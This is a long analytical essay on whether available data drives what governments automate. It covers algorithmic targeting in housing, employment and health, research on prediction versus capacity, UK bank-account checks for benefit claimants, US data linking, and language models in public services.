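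The new tool has not clearly made access to housing more equal. Researchers who compared the periods before and after the change found that the old questionnaire tended to score white clients higher than Black clients, while the new tool scored both groups similarly. But white clients had been getting housing at higher rates, and the researchers found no evidence that this gap had narrowed. They attributed this partly to eligibility rules, such as those on veterans and chronic homelessness, and partly to a substitute questionnaire that the county uses when a person has too few records for the model. Better scores from the model therefore do not help people who lack those records.

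### The same forecast, two different queues

Employment services have kept detailed files on jobseekers for decades, and many now use them to predict who will struggle to find work, which is called profiling. The US programme that scores unemployment claimants is based on a 1993 law that directs extra help to those most likely to still be out of work when their regular benefits run out.

Austria's public employment service drew a different conclusion from similar data. It built a model that sorted jobseekers into three groups by their chance of finding work, and planned to concentrate support on the middle group. It reasoned that people with good prospects would find jobs anyway, and that support for people with poor prospects was expensive and seldom worked. The model lowered the predicted chances of women and people over 50, and lowered them further for women with care duties. The country's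 data protection authority stopped the planned national launch in 2020, and a long court dispute followed.

The Austrian model may have predicted employment accurately, but its predictions partly reflected how employers treat women and older workers. Using them to ration support would have disadvantaged those people a second time. The forecast also did not settle whom to help. The American law and the Austrian service used the same kind of prediction but gave priority to different people, because the support had a different purpose in each country.

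### Better forecasts or more places

An agency that rations help can spend its next pound on a better forecast or on more places. Perdomo (2024), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, worked out which does more good under simple assumptions. Suppose a school district can tutor some of its pupils, and that the following quantities describe the problem:

- α is the share of pupils whom the district can tutor.
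- μ is the average gain from tutoring, and σ is the standard deviation of the gains, which measures how much they differ between pupils.
- γ is the correlation between the forecast gains and the real ones, so γ² is the share of the variation that the forecast explains.
- z is the point on a standard bell curve that a share α of the population exceeds, and φ(z) is the height of the curve there.

If gains follow a bell curve and the district tutors the pupils with the highest forecasts, the average gain across all pupils is

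V = αμ + γσφ(z)

A lottery would achieve αμ, and the second term is what the forecast adds. If σ is small, everyone gains about the same amount and a lottery does almost as well. Perdomo then defines the prediction-access ratio:

ratio = (increase in V from a small rise in α) / (increase in V from a small rise in γ)

Despite its name, the ratio has access in the numerator, so a value above 1 means that an extra step of access adds more than an equal step of prediction. When places are scarce, the ratio is roughly proportional to γ/α, so it grows as places become scarcer, provided the forecast already has some value.

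An invented district has 10,000 pupils and 500 tutoring places, so α is 0.05. Tutoring adds 2 marks on average, with a standard deviation of 4, and the forecast of each pupil's gain has a γ of 0.4, which means it explains 16% of the variation in gains. Allocating places by lottery would add 1,000 marks in total. Tutoring the pupils forecast to gain most adds about 2,650, so the forecast is worth having. Adding 100 places raises that total by about 456 marks, roughly 11 times the 41 marks gained by raising γ from 0.40 to 0.41 instead.

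The choice also depends on prices. If a place costs £500, the 100 places cost £50,000, and the small improvement in the forecast is better value only if it costs less than about £4,500. But if the forecast improved enough to explain 25% of the variation instead of 16%, the district would gain about 413 marks, nearly as much as from the 100 places, and other districts might be able to share the cost of the software.

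Perdomo thinks cheap improvements of that size are rare. In a typical government data set, such as Wisconsin's records of over 300,000 pupils, adding more cases of the same kind would barely improve predictions. The agency has to learn new facts about each person through tests or interviews, which costs money and intrudes on privacy. Perdomo acknowledges that the result applies only to help that benefits most people who get it, and that it assumes the agency can forecast gains. Few agencies can, as the contrast between targeting risk and targeting effect showed.

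### Finding the long-term unemployed in Germany

Many agencies want to find the people who are worst off, not to maximise total gains. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, adapted the ratio to this aim. In their version α is the share of people whom the agency can screen, β is the share who count as worst off, and R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecast explains. The value of a system is the share of the worst-off whom it reaches:

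V = (probability that a person is both screened and among the worst-off) / β

V is the share of the worst-off group that the agency screens. If that group is 10% of the population, and the agency screens members who make up 4% of the population, along with some people outside the group, V is 0.04/0.10, or 40%.

They proved that a small increase in screening capacity helps more than an equal improvement in R² across the range where most such systems operate. This holds, for example, when the forecast explains between 15% and 85% of the variation and the agency screens no more people than the number who are worst off. Better prediction helps more at the two extremes. When the forecast explains almost nothing, the first useful information brings a large gain. When the forecast is almost perfect and capacity exactly matches need, removing the last errors helps more than screening extra people.

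They then used German administrative records from 2010 to 2015, covering 274,515 jobseekers and 553,980 unemployment spells. They trained their model on spells that began in 2010 and 2011 and tested it on spells that began in 2015. It explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, which is typical for forecasts of this kind. About 15% of spells lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment. The table applies their results to 10,000 new jobseekers, of whom 1,500 would be unemployed for over a year.

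| Jobseekers screened | Long-term unemployed reached with the model | Reached by choosing at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 420 | 150 |
| 2,500 | 840 | 375 |
| 4,000 | about 1,125 | 600 |

Even this weak forecast nearly triples the number of at-risk people reached when the office can see only 1,000 people. But to reach three-quarters of those at risk, the office would have to see 4,000 people, more than twice the number at risk. A decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper reached only 1% to 8% fewer at-risk people than the full model. An office could make up the difference with extra interviews, and caseworkers could explain the tree to the people it sorted.

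This was a research model, and no employment office used it to make decisions. The calculation also treats a needless interview as harmless, which is doubtful where a person can lose their benefit for missing one.

The result about forecasts that explain almost nothing is the most interesting one for the selection claim. A little new data adds most in a function with no usable records, as long as the agency has some capacity to act on it. A function with rich records and a reasonably good model usually needs more staff or places. An agency that keeps refining its existing models because the data is there is therefore probably neglecting the functions where new data would add most, while spending on prediction in functions that need staff or places more.

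### The price of waiting

An agency that collects data for years before it acts can get worse at identifying who is most at risk, as Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe (2025) show in *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions*. In their model, each person has a fixed chance of failing in every period, for instance by losing a home or dropping out of school. The agency has a limited budget for help and sees a noisy signal about each person in each period, so its estimate for each remaining person improves with time. But the people at highest risk, who are the easiest to spot, tend to fail first and leave the group. Those who remain are more alike and harder to rank, so the ranking can get worse even though the individual estimates improve.

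Suppose 100 tenants in a town each have a 30% chance of losing their home in any month, and the council can fully protect 100 households. With a crude forecast today, the council would identify and protect 60 of these tenants. If it waited three months for a perfect forecast, it could protect only about 34, because 70% keep their homes each month and 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.34.

Where help fully prevents failure, Shirali and colleagues derive a date after which waiting cannot improve the result. That date comes earlier when people's risks are more unequal and when the budget is larger. Their simulations, using dropout rates from a US study that followed pupils from 1988, showed the same pattern. They do not claim that acting early is always right. In some real programmes, risks change over time and help works only for some people.

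This result strengthens the case for starting with the records an agency already has, but only for functions that have records. Where an agency has no data to rank people by, the same argument supports giving help widely, or by lottery, while the agency collects data.

### When available data found people whom others missed

Togo had no register of poor households when the pandemic began. It first sent emergency cash to informal workers, whom it identified by the occupation they had given when they registered to vote. To extend the programme to poor rural areas, the government worked with researchers who had access to mobile phone records. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. The researchers surveyed thousands of phone users to estimate how poor each was, then trained a model to predict poverty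 from phone use. They used the model to rank other subscribers in the country's poorest districts, and the government sent money to the phones of those ranked poorest.

Togo's phone model made 4% to 21% fewer exclusion errors, meaning poor people left out, than the geographic options the government had considered. It made 9% to 35% more such errors than a full register of households would have, but Togo had no such register. By using phone companies' billing records, the government reached people within weeks, during a lockdown, whom the geographic options would have missed.

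This counts against the idea that using available data means neglecting need. It does not quite show that existing data was enough, because the phone records became useful only after researchers paid for a survey that measured poverty. People without phones, who are likely to be among the poorest, also remained out of reach.

There is similar evidence from a rich country, where doctors could overrule the cost algorithm's scores but corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled in the programme, but would have made up 29.2% if the hospital had enrolled the same number of patients by predicted chronic conditions. The hospital could therefore have used its own records to find many sick Black patients whom doctors, working from a misleading list, did not enrol.

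Allegheny County's analysts also built a separate model that predicts, when someone enters a shelter, whether they will stay for a long time. The department's *Predicting and Reducing Homelessness in Allegheny County* projects that housing the people at highest risk would prevent about 2.4 times as many shelter days per home as housing the average resident, and 120% more than following the federal criteria for priority. These figures imply that following the federal criteria would prevent only about 9% more shelter days than housing the average resident. The projections count only days in a shelter and leave out nights spent outside, so an agency that allocated all its housing by this measure would make a mistake similar to the hospital's.

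### Checking the target before use

Obermeyer and colleagues found that the algorithm had the wrong target after hospitals had relied on it for years. Others have tried to develop checks that an agency can make before launch. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) proposes three criteria for a model. The first is validity, which means that the model predicts what its designers think it predicts. It comes first because a fair score for the wrong quantity is of little use. The others are value alignment, which covers fairness, privacy and the other concerns of the people affected, and reliability, which means that the model stays dependable as conditions change.

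Three tests of validity from psychology can be used to check a measure of need. Face validity means only that the measure looks sensible, and medical cost meets this test because sick people do cost more. Convergent validity means that the measure agrees with another measure of the same thing. Cost agrees with illness overall, but not when an analyst compares Black and white patients. Discriminant validity means that the measure stays distinct from things it should not measure.

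The county's child welfare tool has some predictive validity, meaning that its scores also forecast related events. Its developers found that children who scored high for the risk of removal from home were also more likely to go to hospital later with injuries. Hospitals record these injuries, not caseworkers, so removal is a more credible proxy for harm. The finding can't show, however, whether the tool exaggerates the risk in families whom officials already watch.

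Such checks depend on what the analyst chooses to compare. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a reliable, well-measured quantity. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* asks whether a model's target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. This question is useful only if someone answers it separately for groups that have had different access to care.

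In 2026 Coston proposed a statistical test for discriminant validity. The analyst names one or more acceptable proxies for the goal and a quantity that the model must not be predicting, such as race. The test then works in four steps:

1. It rescales the model's scores separately for each quantity, so that each gets the best forecast the score can provide.
2. It measures how far each forecast is from the truth for every person.
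3. It compares the errors on the forbidden quantity with those on the acceptable proxies.
4. It passes the model only if the errors on the forbidden quantity are larger by more than chance would explain.

Coston applied the test to a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their admission test and earlier grades. The acceptable proxies were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender but failed badly for race, which was predicted better than any of the three proxies for 91% of students. A version trained to hide race also failed.

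A failure is inconclusive, because the test is designed to limit the risk of passing a bad model and doesn't guarantee that a good one will pass. A good model may fail because there were too few cases. Coston's second example was COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. COMPAS failed the test for both age under 25 and race, though the result for race was close, with a p-value of 0.0255 where the test required 0.025. Coston concludes only that the evidence was insufficient.

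A model can also fail the test for a reason unrelated to what it has learned. A trait that nearly everyone shares is easy to predict without any information. In the law school data 93% of students were white, so a useless score that gave every student the same forecast would have an average error (log loss) of about 0.25 for race, compared with about 0.69 for whether a grade was above or below the median. The score would seem to predict race better than grades. Other measures also suggest that the law school model picked up race, with an AUC of 0.89 for race and at most 0.76 for the acceptable proxies. The COMPAS result for age is weaker, because under-25s are a small minority of defendants and the AUC was slightly higher for re-arrest than for age.

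A model could pass the test by predicting re-arrest better than it predicts race, yet still mostly predict where police patrol. The test also requires the analyst to suspect the right quantity. Someone who accepted cost as a proxy for need and tested the hospital algorithm against race would probably have passed it, since it predicted cost well. Catching the error would have required treating cost as the forbidden quantity and illness as the acceptable one.

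That takes a second measure of need, but not much data on it. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports a method that identified the less biased target in the hospital case using 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. The method worked because the hospital had kept records of diagnoses as well as bills.

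## What happened when new data or language models arrived

If an agency's data determines which functions it automates, automation should change when the data does. Two recent developments offer a rough test of this. Britain and the United States have opened records to agencies that could not use them before, and language models can work with letters and case notes that older software could barely handle.

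The invented benefits agency, which had to choose between three tasks, shows what each development ought to change.

| Invented task | What was missing | With a right to see other bodies' records | With a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag possible overpayments | Nothing | More overpayments to find | Little changes |
| Rank home-care requests by urgency | Notes in a usable form | Little changes | Software can read the notes |
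| Find people who do not claim a benefit | Legal access, a shared identifier, known outcomes | The agency can see incomes | Still no right to see incomes |

If the availability of data determines what the agency automates, it should soon take on home-care requests and non-claimants, where need is greatest. If its budget determines this instead, it will use the new records to look for more overpayments and the language model to cut its own office costs.

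### Bank records in Britain

The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 lets the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) send a bank an Eligibility Verification Notice. The bank must then search its accounts for benefit claimants who seem to break an eligibility rule. Which?'s *Can the DWP check your bank account* gives the two examples DWP has made public: having more than £16,000 in savings while claiming Universal Credit, and appearing to be abroad for more than four weeks while receiving Pension Credit. DWP is keeping the full list secret.

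When an account meets one of these tests, the bank tells DWP who holds it, how much money is in it and the date of a transaction abroad (Rhodes, *Department for Work and Pensions issues first Eligibility Verification Notice*, 2026). DWP does not get full bank statements (IBTimes UK, *Can the DWP See Your Bank Statements?*, 2026). DWP staff review the claim, and a match does not by itself change anyone's payments.

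The bank applies a fixed rule, so DWP needs no past cases to start. But a bank balance can differ from the savings that count towards the limit. Suppose a woman has £17,000 in a joint account, of which £6,000 is her mother's. She would match the rule although her own savings are £11,000. A man with £10,000 at each of two banks is over the limit, but he could be missed because each bank searches only its own accounts. Wrongly matching someone does little harm while staff treat a match as a reason to investigate, as HMRC did in its travel-data pilot but not in the rollout.

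Ministers wanted the bank checks about three years before DWP sent the first notice. The plan to look for claimants with more than £16,000 was already in the news in November 2023, when Prospect published *Why checking benefit claimants bank accounts is a red herring*. In 2024 DWP announced a fraud plan that it expected to save £9 billion by 2027–28, partly through new legal powers. The general election then stopped the Data Bill, which contained the bank power, from becoming law. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that had campaigned against the power and called it "cruel and intrusive", expressed relief in *Government's bank spying plans binned* (2024). Labour won the election and, The Independent reported, set out to revive a similar plan.

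Banks had held these balances all along, so the existence of the data cannot explain the timing. DWP lacked legal access, and two governments of different parties worked to get it. DWP had a purpose for the data before it had access, as HMRC did when it asked for travel records.

Data may still have influenced which problem ministers tackled. A bank balance is direct evidence of undeclared savings, but it reveals little about undeclared partners, another main cause of overpayments. Of several known problems, the government sought new powers over one that banks' records could reveal cheaply. The British evidence fits this weaker version of the selection claim fairly well.

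So far DWP has automated little with the new power. It told UK Parliament on 2 November 2026 that it had issued the first notice and begun a "test and learn" period with a small number of banks. It would not name them, partly because fraudsters might adapt. It expects eventually to cover nearly everyone who receives the benefits concerned, which are Universal Credit, Pension Credit and Employment and Support Allowance. A further answer to UK Parliament a week later explained that ministers need Parliament's approval to add other benefits, and that the Act rules out the State Pension. Banks hold the same information about pensioners' accounts, so the law sets this boundary. (Savings do not affect the State Pension, which gives DWP less reason to look.)

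### Supporters, critics and a second plan

DWP argues that the Act will save money and is fair to taxpayers. Its press release *Biggest fraud crackdown in a generation* put the yearly cost of welfare fraud at £7 billion and the savings from the Bill at £1.5 billion over five years. Those savings average £300 million a year, about 3% of the £9.5 billion that DWP overpaid in 2024–25, and they include savings from the Bill's other measures, such as taking driving licences from people who repeatedly fail to repay.

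Prospect's writer doubted that many claimants had £16,000 to hide, since nine in ten people on Universal Credit were going without essentials. However, DWP's *Spring Statement 2025 health and disability benefit reforms*, an equality analysis, refers to an estimated £1 billion of overpaid Universal Credit, some of which DWP hoped to prevent by checking savings. Both could be right, because the checks could find a real loss even if almost everyone they covered was poor and honest. If all £1 billion went to people with undeclared savings, and each received £8,000 a year, there would be 125,000 of them, fewer than 2% of the roughly 8 million people on the benefit.

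Copson, a legal and policy officer at Big Brother Watch, argues in *DWP's bank account spying plan is an attack on the poor* that it is "wishful thinking" to expect the power to stay within the welfare system. The need for Parliament's approval is some protection, though governments with a majority usually get it.

The equality analysis also describes a separate plan for people to prove their savings when they made a claim or reported a change in their circumstances. They could use Open Banking, which lets customers share account data electronically, or show bank statements in person. In November 2026, *Plans to allow DWP to snoop on benefit claimant bank accounts scrapped* (Lynch, 2026) cited reports that the chancellor, John Healey, had dropped a plan to let officials see the savings of people applying for Universal Credit. *Labour still has an addiction to welfare spending* (Jeffery, 2026)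 attributes the plan to Healey's predecessor, Rachel Reeves. Jeffery accuses the government of going soft when 54% of Britons want lower welfare spending.

The reports probably concern the Open Banking plan, not the Act, because DWP told Parliament on the day Lynch's article appeared that it was still testing the bank checks. If so, the government kept one way of finding undeclared savings and gave up another. The records existed in both cases, and ministers had hoped both would save money, so neither the data nor the budget explanation accounts for the difference. It must come from politics or practical problems.

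It will be hard to tell what the bank checks achieve. OBR's *Welfare trends report* (2026), from Britain's official budget forecaster, traces the pandemic rise in fraud and error mainly to people who made new claims while DWP had relaxed its controls. By 2025–26 the rates had fallen back close to their earlier level, before any bank had searched an account for DWP under the Act, and the forecaster expects them to keep falling. DWP also has more money for checks that don't use bank data. According to Civil Service World's *Budget*, the November 2025 Budget extended Universal Credit case reviews to 2031 and funded a new round of Pension Credit reviews. By October 2026, DWP was committed to gross savings of £14.6 billion by the end of 2030–31 from all its work on fraud, error and debt, it told UK Parliament. If overpayments keep falling, the totals alone will not show how much is due to the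 bank checks, the extra reviewers or the end of the pandemic.

### Linking American databases

In March 2025 US President Trump signed an executive order, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*. The order directed agency heads to give designated federal officials access to unclassified records across agencies, and to seek data from state programmes that receive federal money.

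Supporters of linking government databases can point to the large losses in Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, a temporary programme for people who did not qualify for ordinary unemployment benefit. Weidinger (2026) cites the programme in *The Feds Turn to Big Data to Fight Fraud*. The Department of Labor admitted in August 2023 that 36% of the programme's payments were improper, and Weidinger believes the true losses were higher. He wants Congress and the administration to make databases work together in both permanent programmes and temporary ones created during recessions. His argument has force because a state that cannot see other states' claims can't tell that someone has applied in five of them. But improper payments include honest mistakes and missing paperwork as well as fraud, and linking databases will not fix all of those.

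The timing again suggests that politics mattered more than data. Federal agencies had held the records for decades, and officials had known the scale of the pandemic losses since at least 2023, but the order came two months after a new administration took office.

Officials soon used shared records for purposes other than finding improper payments. In April 2025 the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, agreed to give immigration officers the addresses of some of the people they were pursuing. That November a federal judge temporarily blocked the sharing, ruling that it was probably unlawful. The Department of Homeland Security also linked Social Security records to SAVE, a system originally meant to check whether immigrants qualified for benefits, and made it easier for states to run whole voter rolls through it.

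With SAVE, existing data does seem to have led to a new function. Once officials had a system that could check citizenship by Social Security number, they needed little more than permission to check voters. Yet the administration also wanted tighter controls on voting and immigration, and it chose which records to link with those aims in mind. None of the best-known early uses involved finding people who were missing out on benefits, although linked income records would help with that too. The administration's choices look like those of the invented agency led by its budget, with immigration enforcement added.

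### Why language models need so little data

To build a predictive model that sorts home-care requests, staff would first have to read several thousand old notes and label each as urgent or not. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, say the need for labelled data, method and specialist staff limited the number of such systems.

They can skip this step with a general-purpose model, such as a language model. A manager can describe an urgent request in a sentence or two, paste in a note and ask for an answer. Relins and Birks point out that the extra cost of each new use is the cost of writing a prompt. The text doesn't have to be in neat fields, but the agency still needs the right to process it and a way to check the answers.

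Checking a model can take more data than starting to use it. Suppose the model is wrong about 10% of the time. Staff would have to label about 385 requests to estimate its error rate to within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence. But the dangerous mistake is missing an urgent request. If one request in 20 is urgent, staff would have to read about 1,900 requests to find 96 urgent ones, which would be enough to estimate the share of urgent requests missed only to within about 6 points. Checking whether the model misses more urgent requests from some groups than others would take several times as many.

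### What governments did with them

In spring 2025 Tiago Peixoto, an international civil servant, asked people who build digital services for examples of generative AI automating real public workflows. He received many replies but found them underwhelming (Peixoto 2025, *Why Generative AI Isn't Transforming Government (Yet)*). Nearly all the systems answered questions, searched documents, or drafted or summarised text, and a person decided what to do next. France's Albert helps civil servants draft replies, and Brazil's MARIA summarises legal material for Supreme Court clerks. Utah's tax commission tested chatbots for its roughly 200 call-centre agents, and one model matched or beat the agents in 92% of test cases. The state still kept the tool away from the public. The example closest to full automation was India's Jugalbandi, which lets people lodge simple grievances by voice, mostly about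 social benefits.

Peixoto's review was not representative, as he acknowledges, and models have improved much since. His explanations are still useful for the selection claim because he hardly mentions missing data. He blames public administrations' tendency to digitise existing processes instead of designing new services, budgets that suit one-off purchases better than bills that grow with use, and rules that require the same answer every time. He also thinks governments should use generative AI where skilled help is scarce. He cites a tutoring experiment in Nigeria in which pupils gained nearly two years of typical learning in six weeks.

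Official collections also show limited use. The OECD found long-standing rule-based systems, selective use of machine learning and little generative AI in its 200 cases. Public Sector Tech Watch, the European collection, grew by about a fifth, from nearly 1,500 uses of AI in March 2025 to 1,805 a year later, though some of the increase may be due to better reporting. By contrast, the English councils in the Local Government Association's survey were using or exploring generative tools far more than predictive ones. They had applied AI mostly to internal work, so language models seem to have spread more across office tasks than into neglected public functions.

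### Case notes and claimants' letters

Child welfare is a fair test because caseworkers write a great many notes that older software could not use well. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) describes a Canadian agency that feared it was staying involved with some families for longer than necessary. The agency worked with researchers to see whether software could follow a family's progress through the notes. The researchers ran the language model Llama 3.1 on their own computers because the notes were so sensitive. The model picked out notes relevant to the goals in each family's service plan, and the researchers checked its choices by labelling the same notes by hand.

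The tools could signal that a case was progressing or drifting, which might help a worker spot something left undone. They failed where progress depended on a social worker's judgement, which is where the workers most wanted help. For example, if a plan requires a father to learn to control his anger, software can find a note that he attended a course, but someone who knows the family has to judge whether his children are now safer. If an agency managed its staff by the software's progress reports, it could end up rewarding completed courses, which is how plain text would go wrong under the substitution claim. The study provides no evidence that this happens, because it tested a possible tool and did not follow one in use.

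The case is modest evidence against the claim that governments choose functions to automate because data exist for them, since the agency began with a worry about families. The project depended on workers' notes, so it was limited to what they had written down.

DWP has gone beyond research with its "white mail" system, which scans letters from claimants for signs that the writer may be vulnerable, so that staff can read those letters sooner. The system applies software that reads plain text to a function with serious need, and its purpose is to help claimants rather than check up on them. This makes it one of the better examples of what the selection claim predicts for language software. However, it cannot find claimants in difficulty who don't write to DWP, perhaps because they have stopped opening their post.

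### Police reports and the convenience of a prompt

Police forces once needed years of crime records to forecast burglaries, but they can now ask a general-purpose language model to summarise a witness statement or draft a report. Axon, a large American maker of body cameras, sells a widely publicised product called Draft One that drafts an officer's report from the camera's sound recording. A force that uses Axon's cameras already has the data the tool needs and is already a customer. This fits the claim that governments automate the functions that have data, if that data includes what a vendor's equipment records. But paperwork also takes up a great deal of officers' time, so a force might have picked this task anyway.

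Relins and Birks, who study policing at the University of Leeds, think general-purpose AI undermines the usual ways of making such tools safe. Whoever builds a narrow tool has to define the task, inspect the data and measure errors. A force that writes a prompt can skip all of this. Its staff may then find there is no agreed standard for a good summary. A summary can mislead by leaving things out even if each sentence is true. Bias may lie in word choice, as when a model describes people from one ethnic group as "aggressive" and those from another as "distressed". The model will also produce a fluent explanation of its conclusions, whether or not it reached them that way.

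They also reject the common answer that an officer will check the output. They argue that to find a mistake in a summary of evidence, the officer must already know the right summary or work it out, and so must repeat the work the software was supposed to save. They don't accept that forces can limit close scrutiny to high-stakes uses either, because a summary of an incident looks like routine paperwork until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a child needs protection.

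The argument about checking is overstated for some tasks. An officer can check a short draft against her own memory of the incident faster than she could write one. A model that answers only "urgent" or "not urgent" has a measurable error rate, much like a narrow tool. Relins and Birks would still treat it as general-purpose AI, because the underlying model's properties carry over to the result and a vendor may change the model after the test. Their case is strongest for long summaries of material the reader has not seen.

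They recommend that police forces pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have worked out how to evaluate it in particular tasks. They would have forces prefer a narrow tool where one would do and the data for it exist. Where a narrow tool wouldn't do, the force should record why, so that it adopts general-purpose AI because the tool is "necessary, not merely convenient". Critics usually complain that governments automate the functions that have data, but this advice treats good records as a reason to choose a safer kind of software, and a lack of records as a reason for caution about software that needs none.

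### Has the tool taken the place of the data?

In office work, availability probably still guides what governments automate, at least in part, but what is available is now a tool rather than a set of records. Relins and Birks note that practitioners are driving adoption as much as formal programmes are, and someone drafting an email with a chatbot has not first asked which public function most needs help. City officials who found new AI features in software they already had, and English councils unsure where the AI they had bought could add value, also seem to have had the tool before identifying a problem for it to solve.

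The new version explains less about decisions on benefits, care or liberty. An agency can buy the same model for any of these, yet Peixoto found hardly any agencies that let a model decide. Officials still have to connect the model to their case systems, find a legal basis and answer for mistakes. The invented agency could now use a model to read its home-care notes, but the model would not give it the right to see the incomes of people who never applied.

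A drafting tool also changes the substitution problem, because it has no stated target for anyone to object to. A manager who wants evidence that the tool works will probably count the minutes it saves, because they are easy to count. Saving time matters, but it doesn't show whether the letters became clearer or the reports more accurate.

Language models also reached governments while funding, law and political pressure were changing. British ministers were promoting AI as a way to close the gap between demand and budgets, and a government review estimated that fully digitising public services would save over £45 billion a year. Councils were short of staff. New tools, tight budgets or ministerial pressure could therefore each explain a rise in chatbot use after 2022. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare agencies that faced the same pressures but gained the tools,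 or the legal access, at different times. DWP's gradual extension of the bank checks could provide such a comparison if the department published which banks joined and when, but it has declined to do so during the test period.
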